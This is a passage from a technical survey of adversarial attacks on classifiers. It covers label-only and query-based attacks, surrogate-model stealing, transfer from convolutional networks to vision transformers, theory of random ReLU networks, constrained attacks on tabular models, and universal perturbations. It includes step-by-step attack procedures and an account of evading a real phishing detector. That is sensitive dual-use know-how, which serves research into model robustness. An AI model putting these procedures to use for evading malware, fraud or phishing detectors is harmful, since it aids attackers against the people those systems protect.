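Every candidate that Square Attack tries uses the full perturbation budget. An even shift across a patch affects a convolutional filter more than scattered changes, which tend to cancel within the filter. A defence that only makes gradients useless doesn't stop this search, which is one reason AutoAttack includes it. Attackers also use query-based searches against text and graph models, swapping words or changing edges.

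### Following the decision boundary with labels alone

When the service returns only a label, almost every small change to a correctly classified image gives the same answer, so there is no slope to measure. The Boundary Attack, which Brendel and colleagues published in 2017, therefore starts from the other side:

1. Begin with an input that the target already misclassifies, such as random noise or a picture of something else.
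2. Take a small random step that keeps the distance to the original image constant.
3. Take a smaller step towards the original.
4. Query the target. Keep the new point if it is still misclassified, and otherwise try another random step.
5. Adjust the step sizes to how often the steps succeed, and repeat.

The point gradually moves along the decision boundary towards the original image. For a targeted attack, the starting image belongs to the target class, and the attacker keeps only points that the network assigns to that class. Most random steps make little progress, so the attack needs many queries.

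HopSkipJump, a successor from 2019, estimates a direction from the labels. The attacker first finds the boundary by repeatedly halving the line between a misclassified point and the original. Ten queries locate it to within about a thousandth of the line's length. At the boundary, small random steps can change the label. The attacker tries a batch of them, counts each as +1 if the result is misclassified and −1 if not, and averages the steps with these weights. The average points roughly at right angles to the boundary, into the misclassified region. The attacker steps in that direction, then repeats the halving search from the new point and finds a boundary point closer to the original. A later attack, SurFree, uses the geometry of the boundary to reduce the number of queries further, as *Boosting Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging Decision Boundary Information* (Zeng, Gao and colleagues,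 2023) describes.

### Training a surrogate

All these methods spend queries on each image. In 2016 Papernot and colleagues spent them on a copy of the target instead, which can then serve for any number of images. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, credit them with the first use of a stolen model to make adversarial examples. The procedure is:

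1. Collect a small set of suitable inputs, for instance 100 handwritten digits.
2. Query the target and use its answers as labels.
3. Train a surrogate on these pairs. Its architecture need not match the target's.
4. For each input, compute the surrogate's gradient for the label the target gave, and create a new input by moving a fixed step along the gradient's sign. The surrogate's answer changes quickly in this direction, so the target's label there is informative.
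5. Add the new inputs and repeat steps 2 to 4. Each round doubles the set, so six rounds turn 100 inputs into 6,400.
6. Attack the surrogate with any white-box method and send the results to the target.

Papernot and colleagues tried this on a digit classifier hosted by MetaMind, an online machine-learning service, and about 84% of their examples fooled it. In *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?*, Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016) objected that such success rates depended on greatly enlarged perturbations, and argued that a visibly altered image should not count as adversarial.

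A surrogate can be useful to an attacker even if it copies the target poorly. Oliynyk and colleagues distinguish its accuracy on the original task, its fidelity (how often it agrees with the target) and its transferability (the share of its adversarial examples that also fool the target). An attacker interested only in evasion needs only transferability. In the 47 papers on stealing image classifiers that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed, the attacker's data ranged from images like those in the target's training set to none, and few papers stated a threat model explicitly. Attackers also train surrogates for fraud detectors and other tabular models.

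### The first transfer measurements

Szegedy and colleagues published the first table of transfer rates in 2013, for handwritten digits. Examples made on a 200-200-10 perceptron (two hidden layers of 200 units and ten outputs) caused an error of 20.3% on a 100-100-10 perceptron, but only 2.7% on a classifier built on an autoencoder. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, larger than the perturbations' 0.065, caused errors of 0% and 0.8% on the same two networks. The transfer between perceptrons therefore came from the direction of the perturbations. The evidence for transfer to the autoencoder classifier is much weaker, since noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 caused an error of 3.1% on it.

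Szegedy et al. trained two 100-100-10 networks on separate halves of the MNIST training set. Adversarial examples made for one network caused 5.9% error on the other, against 2.4% for noise of about the same size. These perturbations, about 0.06 in size, had only just crossed the first network's decision boundary. Lengthening them to 0.1 without changing their direction raised the error on the second network to 43%, while noise of that size caused 2.7%.

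Rozsa and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples transferred considerably less on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, than on MNIST, and mainly between similar architectures. They took 10,000 ImageNet pictures that eight convolutional networks all classified correctly, and attacked each network with close to the smallest FGSM step that fooled it. Of the examples made on VGG-16, 29.00% fooled VGG-19, a deeper version of the same design. The rate was 12.13% from ResNet-101 to ResNet-50 and 7.97% in the other direction.

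The comparison with MNIST is loose. The highest MNIST rate for unamplified examples, 87.1%, was between two linear classifiers, and 29.00% is higher than the 20.3% between the two perceptrons. The claim about similar architectures has held up better. Rozsa and colleagues also noticed that FGSM examples transferred more often than raw-gradient examples. They suspected that the sign step helps on other networks because it also changes pixels the surrogate hardly uses.

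### Raising the transfer rate

Strengthening an attack on the surrogate can make it less effective on the target. In tests by Wang and colleagues, ten small gradient steps fooled the surrogate, a ResNet-50, on 99.6% of images, while a single FGSM step fooled it on 49.2%. But the single step fooled the other networks more often, because the ten steps had fitted the perturbation to details of the surrogate's weights. Most methods for improving transfer try to prevent this overfitting.

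Momentum does so by averaging over time. The attack keeps a running sum of past gradients and moves along its sign:

gₜ₊₁ = μgₜ + ∇L(x′ₜ, y)/‖∇L(x′ₜ, y)‖₁

x′ₜ₊₁ = Π(x′ₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁))

The factor μ, usually 1, sets how much of the old sum to keep. Dividing by the L1 norm gives every step's gradient the same total size, and Π projects the result back into the budget. Suppose the scaled gradients for one pixel are 3, 2 and −1 in three successive steps. Without momentum, the pixel's change reverses direction on the third step, but with μ = 1 the sum is 4, so the pixel keeps moving in the same direction. Brief reversals often come from small bumps in the surrogate's loss that another network does not share.

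Input-transformation attacks instead average over altered versions of the image. Before each gradient computation, the Diverse Inputs Method randomly resizes the image and pads it. Other attacks shift, rotate, mask or warp it. The perturbation must then work at many alignments, so it cannot depend on exactly where the surrogate's filters fall. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) tilts the image as if it had been photographed at an angle, and averages the gradients of 20 such copies per step. Perspective changes raised the success rate from ResNet-50 to ConViT, a vision transformer, from 13.7% to 49.3%. Elastic warping is more flexible but reached only 23.0%, so more distortion is not always better.

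An ensemble attack averages the losses, logits or probabilities of several surrogates and follows the gradient of the average. A direction that degrades all the surrogates is less likely to depend on a quirk of one network. The benefit depends on how different the surrogates are, and randomly altered copies of one network helped much less than separate networks.

The skip gradient method uses the skip connections in residual networks such as ResNet-50. A residual block adds a correction to its input, zᵢ₊₁ = zᵢ + f(zᵢ), so its derivative is 1 + f′(zᵢ). The 1 comes from the skip connection, which carries the input past the block's layers. During backpropagation the attacker replaces the derivative with 1 + γf′(zᵢ), where γ is below 1, and leaves the network's predictions unchanged. A gradient path through k corrections is multiplied by γᵏ, so with γ = 0.5 a path through three corrections counts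 for an eighth as much as before. The attack then relies more on short paths to the early layers, whose simple features resemble those of other networks.

The following success rates, in per cent, come from Wang and colleagues, who used 1,000 ImageNet images and an L∞ budget of 16/255. ViT is a vision transformer, and the surrogate is ResNet-50 unless stated otherwise.

| Attack | On ResNet-50 itself | On VGG-16 | On ViT |
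|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 49.2 | 54.6 | 11.9 |
| Basic iterative method, ten steps | 99.6 | 36.5 | 7.5 |
| With momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 14.5 |
| Momentum and skip gradients | 100.0 | 73.2 | 18.9 |
| Momentum and random resizing | 98.7 | 71.0 | 27.5 |
| Momentum, four convolutional surrogates | 99.4 | 100.0 (a surrogate here) | 32.2 |
| OPS | 99.8 | 98.8 | 90.6 |

OPS combines many random transformations with random perturbations. Its result on ViT shows that attacks can transfer from convolutional networks to transformers at higher rates than the low ones in the other rows. OPS was much less effective when it had to make the target give one chosen wrong answer, and its success rate on ViT fell to 13.0%.

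Small differences between methods deserve little weight. Wang and colleagues found that several newer attacks did not beat older ones when tested under the same conditions. An attack that shuffles and rotates blocks of the image had a 54.3% success rate when transferred from ResNet-50 to ViT in their tests, but 48.8% in *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples*. The success rate also counts every wrong answer, including those the target would have given without an attack. This probably explains why the basic iterative method appears to succeed on 39.7% of images against an adversarially trained network but on only 7.5% against ViT.

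### Between convolutional networks and vision transformers

Adversarial examples transfer better from transformers to convolutional networks than in the other direction. In 2023, Zeng and colleagues used a momentum attack to generate examples on four convolutional networks and tested them on ten transformers. The examples fooled the transformers 27% to 30% of the time on average, depending on which convolutional network was used to generate them. Examples from ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, fooled six convolutional networks 53.2% of the time.

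*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) found the same imbalance with seven newer attacks. Attacks made on Inception-v3 fooled ViT-B/16 on 20.4% to 56.7% of images, while attacks made on ViT-B/16 fooled Inception-v3 on 66.6% to 84.1%. The gap narrowed from 46 percentage points for the weakest attack to 27 for the strongest.

Work from 2026 has concentrated on the harder direction of transfer, from convolutional networks to transformers. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) searches for the perturbation in the latent space of a generative model instead of pixel by pixel. Its attacks built on ResNet-50 had a 71.3% success rate against ViT-B/16, 21.8 points above the best earlier method in its comparison. By August, the strongest variant in *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* fooled four transformers on 58.5% to 86.9% of images, against at least 98.5% for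 the convolutional networks. LeViT, which begins with convolutional layers, was the easiest transformer to fool. ConViT was the hardest, even though its attention layers start out imitating convolutions, so the amount of convolution in a design does not predict its resistance.

Attacks usually transfer more easily between networks of the same architecture family than between families. In medical imaging, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) measured transfer rates of 91.1% to 93.4% between vision transformers and 72% to 82.4% between convolutional networks.

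An attacker who can query the target a few times can try several transferred examples. *NAT* (2025) trained 40 generators on VGG-16, each aimed at a different neuron, so that an attacker could try their outputs in turn. The average success rate on seven transformers was 25.0% with one try, 44.9% with ten and 53.5% with 40. Even 40 queries is far fewer than the thousands that score-based attacks often need.

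### What the networks share

If adversarial perturbations contain patterns that predict the class, as Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019, different networks trained on similar data will learn many of the same patterns, and their gradients should partly align. Zeng and colleagues found an average cosine of only 0.016 between the gradients of Inception-v3 and Inception-v4. That is still about eight times the typical cosine of two random directions in an image of 299 × 299 pixels. An attacker using natural evolution strategies would need roughly 140 queries to estimate the gradient equally well. Averaging the surrogate's gradient over 20 points near its decision boundary raised the cosine to 0.023, and attacks based on this average transferred better.

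They also offer an explanation for the lopsided transfer. In random directions, the decision boundary was about 82 to 83 pixel levels away for two transformers and 66 to 68 for two Inception networks. Along each network's own gradient, the distances were similar: 24 to 26 for the transformers and 26 to 34 for the Inception networks. On this account, a transformer is no harder to fool with its own gradient, but a perturbation computed on another network must be larger to fool it. Four networks are a small sample, and similarity of architecture clearly matters too. ViT-B's momentum examples fooled nine other transformers about 70% of the time on average, compared with 53.2% for convolutional networks.

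Part of the difference may be that convolutional networks depend more on textures and transformers more on overall structure. *Season* (2026) is based on this idea and handles fine detail and coarse structure separately. Adding this step to one existing attack raised its success rate on ViT-B/16 from 30.6% to 40.5%.

The superposition account predicts more exactly when attacks will transfer. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) proves that if one model's feature directions are a rotated or mirrored copy of another's, both models have the same optimal attack directions, because rotation and mirroring preserve the angles between features. In its toy models, 98% of attacks transferred when the models had learned nearly the same feature geometry, 33% when the geometries were partly alike, and 5% when they were unrelated. Nobody has shown that shared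 feature geometry explains transfer between large image networks.

Networks can resemble each other in their pretraining and training data as well as their architecture. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that a shared backbone (the main feature-extracting network) mattered more for one attack, while shared pretraining and training data mattered more for a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack. Two services with different architectures may therefore share a weakness if both started from the same pretrained model.

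Adversarial training makes a network harder to attack directly, but it can also make the network a better surrogate for attacking others. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) attributes this to adversarially trained networks relying more on the shape and parts of objects and less on incidental texture, so perturbations made on them disrupt features that many other networks depend on. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that adversarially trained classifiers were sensitive in similar regions of the image even when their architectures differed. Plain PGD transferred between these classifiers about as well as OPS, so replacing one robust classifier with another may give little protection against an attacker who has already fooled the first.

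## Multilayer perceptrons, from random networks to tabular data

A multilayer perceptron has no filters, memory or graph for an attacker to exploit, so attacks on it show how much of neural networks' vulnerability comes from weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions alone. Szegedy and colleagues measured how much they had to change MNIST digits before a classifier got every training digit wrong. They defined distortion as the root mean square change per pixel on a 0-to-1 scale, which for 784 pixels is the L2 length of the change divided by 28.

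| Classifier | Test error | Average distortion at 0% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, light penalty on large weights | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Perceptron, two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Perceptron, two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 |

The hidden layers removed more than three quarters of the test errors but hardly changed the distortion. Adversarial examples therefore do not require depth, and two extra layers do not prevent them. The comparison used only one dataset, and the weight penalties differed between the linear model and the perceptrons. The search also finds only approximate minima, so the smallest distortions for the perceptrons may be lower than those it found.

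Szegedy and colleagues also trained a perceptron on a constantly renewed pool of adversarial examples. Its test error fell below 1.2%, against 1.6% with weight decay alone and about 1.3% with dropout. The gain appeared only when they attacked the outputs of the hidden layers as well as the images. These error rates measure ordinary accuracy, not resistance to attack.

### Why random networks have adversarial examples

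Later work proved that perceptrons of many shapes have this weakness even with random weights, before any training. The reason is easiest to see in a linear function f(x) = w · x with a random weight vector w. Its output is ‖w‖ · ‖x‖ · cos θ, where θ is the angle between w and x. When the number of dimensions d is large, a random w is almost at right angles to any given x, so cos θ is typically only about 1/√d in size. The output is therefore small compared with ‖w‖ · ‖x‖, while the gradient is w. Moving x by |f(x)|/‖w‖, or about ‖x‖/√d, along the gradient or against it, whichever shrinks the output, brings the output to zero. That distance is 3.6% of the image's length ‖x‖ for an image of 784 pixels, and 0.26% for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels.

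A ReLU network without biases behaves similarly. On each of its linear pieces, f(x) = ∇f(x) · x. With random weights the gradient points in a random direction, so the output is again small compared with ‖∇f(x)‖ · ‖x‖. The hard part of a proof is showing that the gradient stays large and roughly constant over the distance the attacker has to move the input.

Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved this for networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. The network has a single output, whose sign is the predicted class. For any fixed x other than zero, with a probability that approaches 1 as d grows, following the gradient over a path of length

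Õ(‖x‖/√d)

flips the sign. The Õ hides constants and logarithms. In the proof, the weights are scaled so that an input of length √d gives an output no larger than about √(ln d). A random layer that narrows can still produce outputs in every direction when many of its inputs are switched off, so it shrinks the gradient by at most a constant factor c. After t layers the gradient has a length of at least cᵗ. A path of length c⁻ᵗ√(ln d) switches too few units to break this bound, and along it the output changes by at least √(ln d), enough to cross zero.

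The theorem holds for any distribution of inputs. Earlier proofs, such as one by Fawzi and colleagues in 2018, relied on the geometry of the data and applied to every possible classifier. Daniely and Schacham consider their result more relevant because people solve the same tasks without being fooled, so a robust classifier presumably exists.

In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021), the hidden layer can be much wider than the input. The network is

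f(x) = (1/√k) · Σⱼ aⱼ ψ(wⱼ · x)

with k hidden units, random signs aⱼ, random weight vectors wⱼ of length about 1, and a nonlinear function ψ. For an input of length √d and a smooth ψ, both the output and the gradient have a size of order 1, while the curvature is only about 1/√d. A step of constant length therefore barely changes the gradient, and one such step is enough to flip the sign. For smooth ψ the proof covers any large width that grows more slowly than exponentially in d. For ReLU units it also requires k to be somewhat larger than d. Bubeck and colleagues regard the result as theoretical support for the linear explanation of adversarial examples. In the ReLU case the attacker can even use the same direction, Σⱼ aⱼwⱼ, for different inputs.

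Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the proof to any fixed number of layers, provided that no layer is extremely narrow compared with the widest. With probability at least 1 − δ (here a small failure probability, not a perturbation), a single step along the gradient flips the sign and satisfies

‖step‖/‖x‖ ≤ C · √(log(1/δ)/d)

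The constant C grows exponentially with depth, so the guarantee weakens for deeper networks. Some limit on depth is necessary, because if the number of layers grows as a suitable power of d, a random network can compute an almost constant function, which has no adversarial examples but is useless as a classifier.

The constants in the proof are far from practical. For one hidden layer, it assumes that the narrowest width exceeds the 240th power of a multiple of the logarithm of the largest width. Even for a largest width of 1,000, that power has about 200 digits. Experiments by Bubeck and colleagues on random networks with one to six hidden layers give better evidence about networks of ordinary size. With one hidden layer and more than about 50 inputs and 50 hidden units, a gradient step flipped the sign for all 10,000 samples. Deeper networks needed larger dimensions before this happened.

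### What training changes

The theorems establish that a random network's output is sensitive to small changes in the input. Flipping the output's sign causes no error in the usual sense, because the sign has no correct value. The proofs do not cover the effects of training. Training aligns the weights with patterns in the data, so the gradient no longer points in a random direction relative to the input. It can also push the output away from zero on familiar examples. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay nearly linear around their inputs.

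In a small test, Daniely and Schacham trained perceptrons of depth 2 to 8, with 100 units in every hidden layer, to tell even digits from odd ones. They scaled each MNIST image to a norm of 28, so that ‖x‖/√d equals 1, and attacked 1,000 images by gradient descent. For most images they found an adversarial example within a distance of a few units. The hidden layers all had the same width, so the effect extends beyond the narrowing networks that the theorem covers.

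The distortions from 2013 agree with this result. MNIST pixels have a root mean square value of about 0.33, so a perturbation of length ‖x‖/√d corresponds to a distortion of about 0.012. The measured distortions of about 0.06 are five times as large, which is still a small multiple of Daniely and Schacham's scale. Trained perceptrons thus seem somewhat harder to fool than the random-weight estimate suggests, though the two tests used different tasks and attacks. Adversarial training can make a network behave less linearly. Bubeck and colleagues note that networks trained against single gradient steps can withstand those steps but still fail against several smaller ones.

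### Why a norm ball does not fit a table

Multilayer perceptrons remain a standard choice for tabular data, such as loan applications or the measured properties of a program. An L∞ budget allows the same maximum change in every column, which makes sense for pixels but not for a table. With ε = 0.1 in the original units, an attacker could change an applicant's age by about five weeks and their income by ten cents. Dividing each column by its range puts the columns on a common scale, but a change of a tenth of the range may still be easy to fake in one column and impossible in another.

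Categorical features cause a further problem because perceptrons usually receive them in one-hot form, with one column per category, a 1 for the category that applies and 0 for the rest. Changing "single" to "married" changes two columns by 1 each. An L∞ budget below 1 therefore rules out every real change of category but allows meaningless rows, such as one that is 0.9 single and 0.1 married. A budget of 1 allows every categorical feature to change at once.

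The columns also depend on each other. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a web page on which 100% of the links are empty and 20% lead to other sites. Each number is possible, but no page can have both. Even if such a row fools the classifier, the attacker cannot build a phishing page that matches it.

### Changing as few features as possible

One response is to limit the number of changed features (L0). Papernot and colleagues introduced the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) for this purpose in 2015. Let Fⱼ(x) be the probability of class j and t the target class. For each feature i, the attacker computes how an increase would affect the target and how it would affect all the other classes together:

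Aᵢ = ∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ,  Bᵢ = Σⱼ≠ₜ ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ

The saliency of the feature is Aᵢ · |Bᵢ| if Aᵢ is positive and Bᵢ negative, and zero otherwise. The attacker then:

1. raises the feature with the highest saliency (the image version picks pairs of pixels),
2. computes the derivatives again at the new input, and
3. repeats until the network predicts t or the allowed number of changes runs out.

With only two classes, the probabilities add up to 1, so Bᵢ = −Aᵢ and the saliency is Aᵢ². The attack therefore picks the feature with the steepest gradient towards the target.

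This suits malware detectors whose features record whether a program requests a certain permission or calls a certain function. As in the attacks on PDF detectors, the attacker usually only adds features, turning zeros into ones, since removing one may break the program. Attackers have also used GANs to propose such additions. The attacker must then build a working program that matches the changed features.

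An attack that changes only a few features may also have to change each one by a large amount. Daniely and Schacham consider a linear classifier with inputs between −1 and 1, weights no larger than 1/√d and a score of at least 1. For d = 784, changing one feature across its whole range moves the score by at most 2/28, so the attacker must change at least 14 features to bring the score to zero. Changing only one or two would require values outside the allowed range. An L0 attack works best when the model relies heavily on a few columns.

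### Attacks that follow the rules of the table

CaFA combines limits on the size and the number of changes with rules learned from the data. Its first part, TabPGD, adapts projected gradient descent to mixed columns:

1. Start from a random valid row close to the original.
2. Move each numerical column along the sign of its gradient, by a step proportional to the column's range Rᵢ.
3. Round integer columns to whole numbers. For each categorical column, add up the gradients of its one-hot entries over all steps so far and select the category with the highest total.
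4. Clip numerical values to their permitted range and to within ε · Rᵢ of the original.
5. Stop when the model makes an error, or after 100 steps.

With ε = 1/30, a column with a range of 60 years can change by two years. If the attacker cannot alter a column, the attack sets that column's gradient and change to zero. The ε limit does not apply to categories, so a second procedure reduces the number of changed columns. It runs TabPGD repeatedly and after each run freezes the column with the lowest gᵢδᵢ/Rᵢ, which is roughly the column that contributed least to raising the loss.

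Rules between columns are written as denial constraints, each a list of conditions that must never all hold together. In a bank's marketing data, for instance, a client the bank has never contacted before cannot have a recorded outcome from an earlier campaign. An algorithm extracts thousands of these rules from the training data. If the adversarial row breaks any of them, a logic solver searches for values that satisfy them all while changing as few columns as it can. The attack's loss can instead include a penalty for broken rules, but this does not guarantee a valid final row.

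CaFA uses limits on effort as a proxy for cost. In 2022, Kireev and colleagues represented cost more directly by assigning a price to each change. This is closer to how a fraudster would think, but someone has to set the prices for every new dataset.

Ben-Tov and colleagues attacked a perceptron with five hidden layers of 128 units and TabNet, an attention-based network for tables. The table gives the percentage of test rows that the model misclassified and that satisfied the rules. The last column is for ordinary PGD, run with an almost unlimited budget and without enforcing the rules.

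| Dataset | CaFA on the perceptron | CaFA on TabNet | Ordinary PGD on the perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing pages | 58.5 | 44.1 | 0.3 |
| Bank marketing | 27.3 | 17.6 | 4.9 |
| Adult (census incomes) | 32.4 | 43.7 | 3.5 |

Ordinary PGD made the perceptron misclassify every row, but almost none of the altered rows were possible. A success rate that ignores whether rows are possible can be almost meaningless for tabular data. CaFA's successful attacks on the perceptron changed, on average, only three or four of the 10 to 13 columns. TabNet resisted attacks better than the perceptron on two datasets and worse on the third. The success rates also include rows that the models misclassified without an attack, which made up 11% of the bank data for the perceptron.

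On the bank data, the rules accepted 88.3% of genuine test rows and caught 75.1% of deliberately invalid ones, so feasible success rates can be too low or too high. An earlier study (Sheatsley et al., 2021) concluded that such constraints make models considerably more robust, with attacks succeeding on at most 60% of phishing rows. CaFA reached 87.6% under the same type of constraints, so much of the apparent protection came from weak attacks.

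Ben-Tov and colleagues also tried the attack on 11 real phishing pages. In one case, the changes CaFA produced were to make the address one character longer, use one fewer digit and add an email function. They put the function in code that never runs, and the page looked and worked as before but evaded their detector. The best versions of the attack succeeded on about 55% of the pages. Using the learned rules worked no better here than only limiting the number of columns changed, because the rules missed subtle relations between the different percentages of links.

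### Two benchmarks

*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) compared five attacks on four models and eleven datasets. The attacks were FGSM, the basic iterative method, PGD, DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack, all developed for images. The models were logistic regression (a linear classifier), a multilayer perceptron and two transformers for tables, TabTransformer and FT-Transformer. The benchmark scaled numerical columns to between 0 and 1. The table shows each model's accuracy, averaged here over the eleven datasets, and the L∞ budget at which PGD's success stopped rising on four of the datasets.

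| Model | Mean accuracy | Adult | Electricity prices | Higgs (particle physics) | jm1 (software defects) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 73.9% | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.07 | 0.5 |
| Perceptron | 79.5% | 1 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.1 |
| TabTransformer | 78.4% | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.3 |
| FT-Transformer | 79.5% | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.3 |

He and colleagues conclude that logistic regression was the most vulnerable model on purely numerical data, and that the transformers were more robust on mixed data. The budgets at which the attacks' success rate levelled off do not support a simple ranking, because the perceptron has the largest budget on Adult and the smallest on jm1, and the median over all eleven datasets is 0.3 for every model. A budget of 0.3 lets an attacker move a column by almost a third of its range, and a budget of 1 allows any value. The budgets also do not show how high the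 success rate was when it levelled off.

Across the benchmark, DeepFool offered the best balance between succeeding often and changing the data little. FGSM, the basic iterative method and PGD succeeded often but altered nearly all the numerical columns. On mixed data, PGD also changed about half of the one-hot columns, which He and colleagues attribute to its projection step. Its random start is a likelier cause. It moves every column, and clipping the values to the range from 0 to 1 then reverses about half of the moves. If so, most of the changes to one-hot columns would be noise, and they would not produce valid categories.

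Poorly chosen attack settings can also make a model look robust. Against FT-Transformer on a physics dataset, the basic iterative method's success rate fell from 100% to about 40% when the perturbation budget grew. The drop disappeared when He et al. reduced the step size from 0.2 to 0.05 and doubled the number of steps to 20.

AURORA, an open-source tool from November 2026, deals with implausible rows by giving them less weight. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, include five attacks, of which only Carlini and Wagner's needs gradients. Versions with constraints round integers and keep the highest entry of each one-hot group. The tool then measures the distance between the original and the altered row and compares it with a threshold:

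T = 2C + Σⱼ |median(Xⱼ)|

C is the number of categorical features, and the sum runs over the numerical ones. A successful attack counts in full up to a distance of T. It counts for 55% at 1.5T, 10% at 2T, and progressively less beyond that. Invalid categories add to the distance.

This threshold is generous because each change of category adds 2 to the distance, so an attacker can change every category in the row without a penalty if the numbers stay the same. The extra distance for invalid categories also applies only to rows that exceed the threshold, so a slightly invalid row near the original still counts in full. Silva and colleagues demonstrated AURORA on network intrusion detection with CatBoost, a model built from decision trees, so this provides no new evidence about perceptrons.

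### A small perceptron against tabular foundation models

A perceptron can also serve as the attacker's surrogate. Tabular foundation models such as TabPFN and TabICL have learned from many tables. The user supplies labelled rows along with the rows to classify, and the model predicts the missing labels without changing its weights. Nassiri, Challa and colleagues attacked TabPFN-2.5, TabICL and XGBoost, a widely used tree-based model, on two network traffic datasets in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (November 2026). A tree model's output is constant between its split points, so its input gradient is zero almost everywhere.

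For each target, they trained a perceptron with two hidden layers of 128 units to imitate the target's probabilities. They then ran 50 steps of PGD with momentum on the perceptron and sent the altered rows to the target. In most settings, the attack changed more of the target's correct predictions than random noise with the same L∞ budget did, so the small perceptron had learned directions that also affected the predictions of much more complex models.

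The attack could change every feature and did not have to produce whole numbers, keep columns consistent or follow the rules of network protocols. Nassiri and colleagues therefore treat the result as a weakness of the models in feature space, and do not claim that an intruder could generate the corresponding traffic. Given CaFA's results with ordinary PGD, the share of successful adversarial rows that are possible in practice could be very small. Attackers had a more direct route through the labelled context rows. When Nassiri and colleagues planted a backdoor trigger in 10 of 2,000 such rows in one dataset, TabPFN-2.5 classified 95.9% of malicious rows with the trigger as harmless, and TabICL 99.7%.

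## Convolutional networks, from pixel noise to printed patches

A perceptron gives every pixel its own weights, while a convolutional network slides the same small filters across the whole image. For one filter w with bias b, the response at position p is

z(p) = σ( Σᵤ w(u) · x(p + u) + b )

where u runs over the positions inside the filter, typically 3 × 3 pixels. Because of this weight sharing, a pattern that moves ten pixels to the right produces the same response ten pixels to the right. An attacker who has found a pattern that strongly excites the features of one class can therefore put it almost anywhere in the picture. Weight sharing does not extend to size or angle. When the pattern grows or rotates, different pixels meet each weight and the response may disappear, which became a serious difficulty for printed attacks.

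Pooling makes the position matter even less. Max pooling keeps only the largest response in each small window, so one strong response replaces the weaker ones around it. Many classifiers also average each feature over the whole grid just before the last layer. Suppose a feature has the value 2 everywhere on a 7 × 7 grid. If an attacker raises it to 50 at four positions, the average rises to 5.9, although 92% of the grid is unchanged.

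Deeper units also depend on larger parts of the image. A unit's receptive field, the region of pixels that can influence it, measures 3 × 3 after one layer of 3 × 3 filters and 5 × 5 after two. It grows faster after each pooling step, and in VGG-16 it reaches 212 × 212 pixels of a 224 × 224 image by the last pooling layer. A small region can thus influence almost every high-level feature, including those that describe objects elsewhere in the image.

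### The nearest boundary, for one image or for all

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, looked for the smallest L2 change that alters a network's answer. They treated the network as linear around the current input x′, so that the boundary with each other class becomes a flat surface at a known distance. Let fₖ be the score of class k and c the original class. The attack then:

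1. computes, for every other class k, the score difference dₖ = fₖ(x′) − f_c(x′) and the gradient difference wₖ = ∇fₖ(x′) − ∇f_c(x′),
2. picks the class m with the smallest |dₖ|/‖wₖ‖₂, the estimated distance to that class's boundary,
3. moves x′ by (|dₘ|/‖wₘ‖₂²) · wₘ, which leads straight to the flat boundary, and
4. repeats these steps until the label changes, then lengthens the total perturbation by 2% to make sure it crosses the real boundary.

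The class with the nearest boundary isn't always the runner-up. If class A trails by 2 and its gradient difference has length 4, its boundary is 0.5 away. If class B trails by 3 but its gradient difference has length 10, its boundary is only 0.3 away, so the attack moves the input toward B.

For CaffeNet and GoogLeNet, two convolutional classifiers of ImageNet photographs, the average perturbation was 0.27% and 0.19% of the image's L2 length. FGSM needed 3.5% and 4.7% to fool 90% of the images, which would make GoogLeNet the more robust of the two instead of CaffeNet. The comparison puts FGSM at a disadvantage, since its sign step is the best choice for L∞ and not for L2, but it shows that a crude attack can reverse a robustness ranking. On MNIST, the convolutional network LeNet required a change of 20% and a perceptron 11%. Convolution may explain the difference, though one network of each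 kind is weak evidence.

A DeepFool perturbation fits one image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, built a single perturbation v that works on most images:

1. Start with v = 0 and a set of ordinary images.
2. Take the next image x. If the network already labels x + v differently from x, skip it.
3. Otherwise use DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that alters the label of x + v.
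4. Add this change to v and project v back into the budget.
5. Go through the set again until v changes the labels of the desired share of images.

They computed v from 10,000 training images and tested it on 50,000 others. Pixel values ranged from 0 to 255, and they limited v to an L∞ norm of 10 or an L2 norm of 2,000, the latter about 4% of an average image's L2 norm. The table gives the percentage of test images whose predicted label changed, whether or not the original prediction was right.

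| Network | L∞ budget of 10 | L2 budget of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 93.3 | 85.6 |
| VGG-F | 93.7 | 87.0 |
| VGG-16 | 78.3 | 90.3 |
| VGG-19 | 77.8 | 84.5 |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9 | 82.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0 | 88.5 |

A perturbation computed from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new pictures. The perturbation computed for VGG-19 also changed over 53% of labels on each of the other networks. Retraining VGG-F on perturbed images lowered the fooling rate of a newly computed perturbation from 93.7% to 76.2%, and a second round of retraining did not lower it further.

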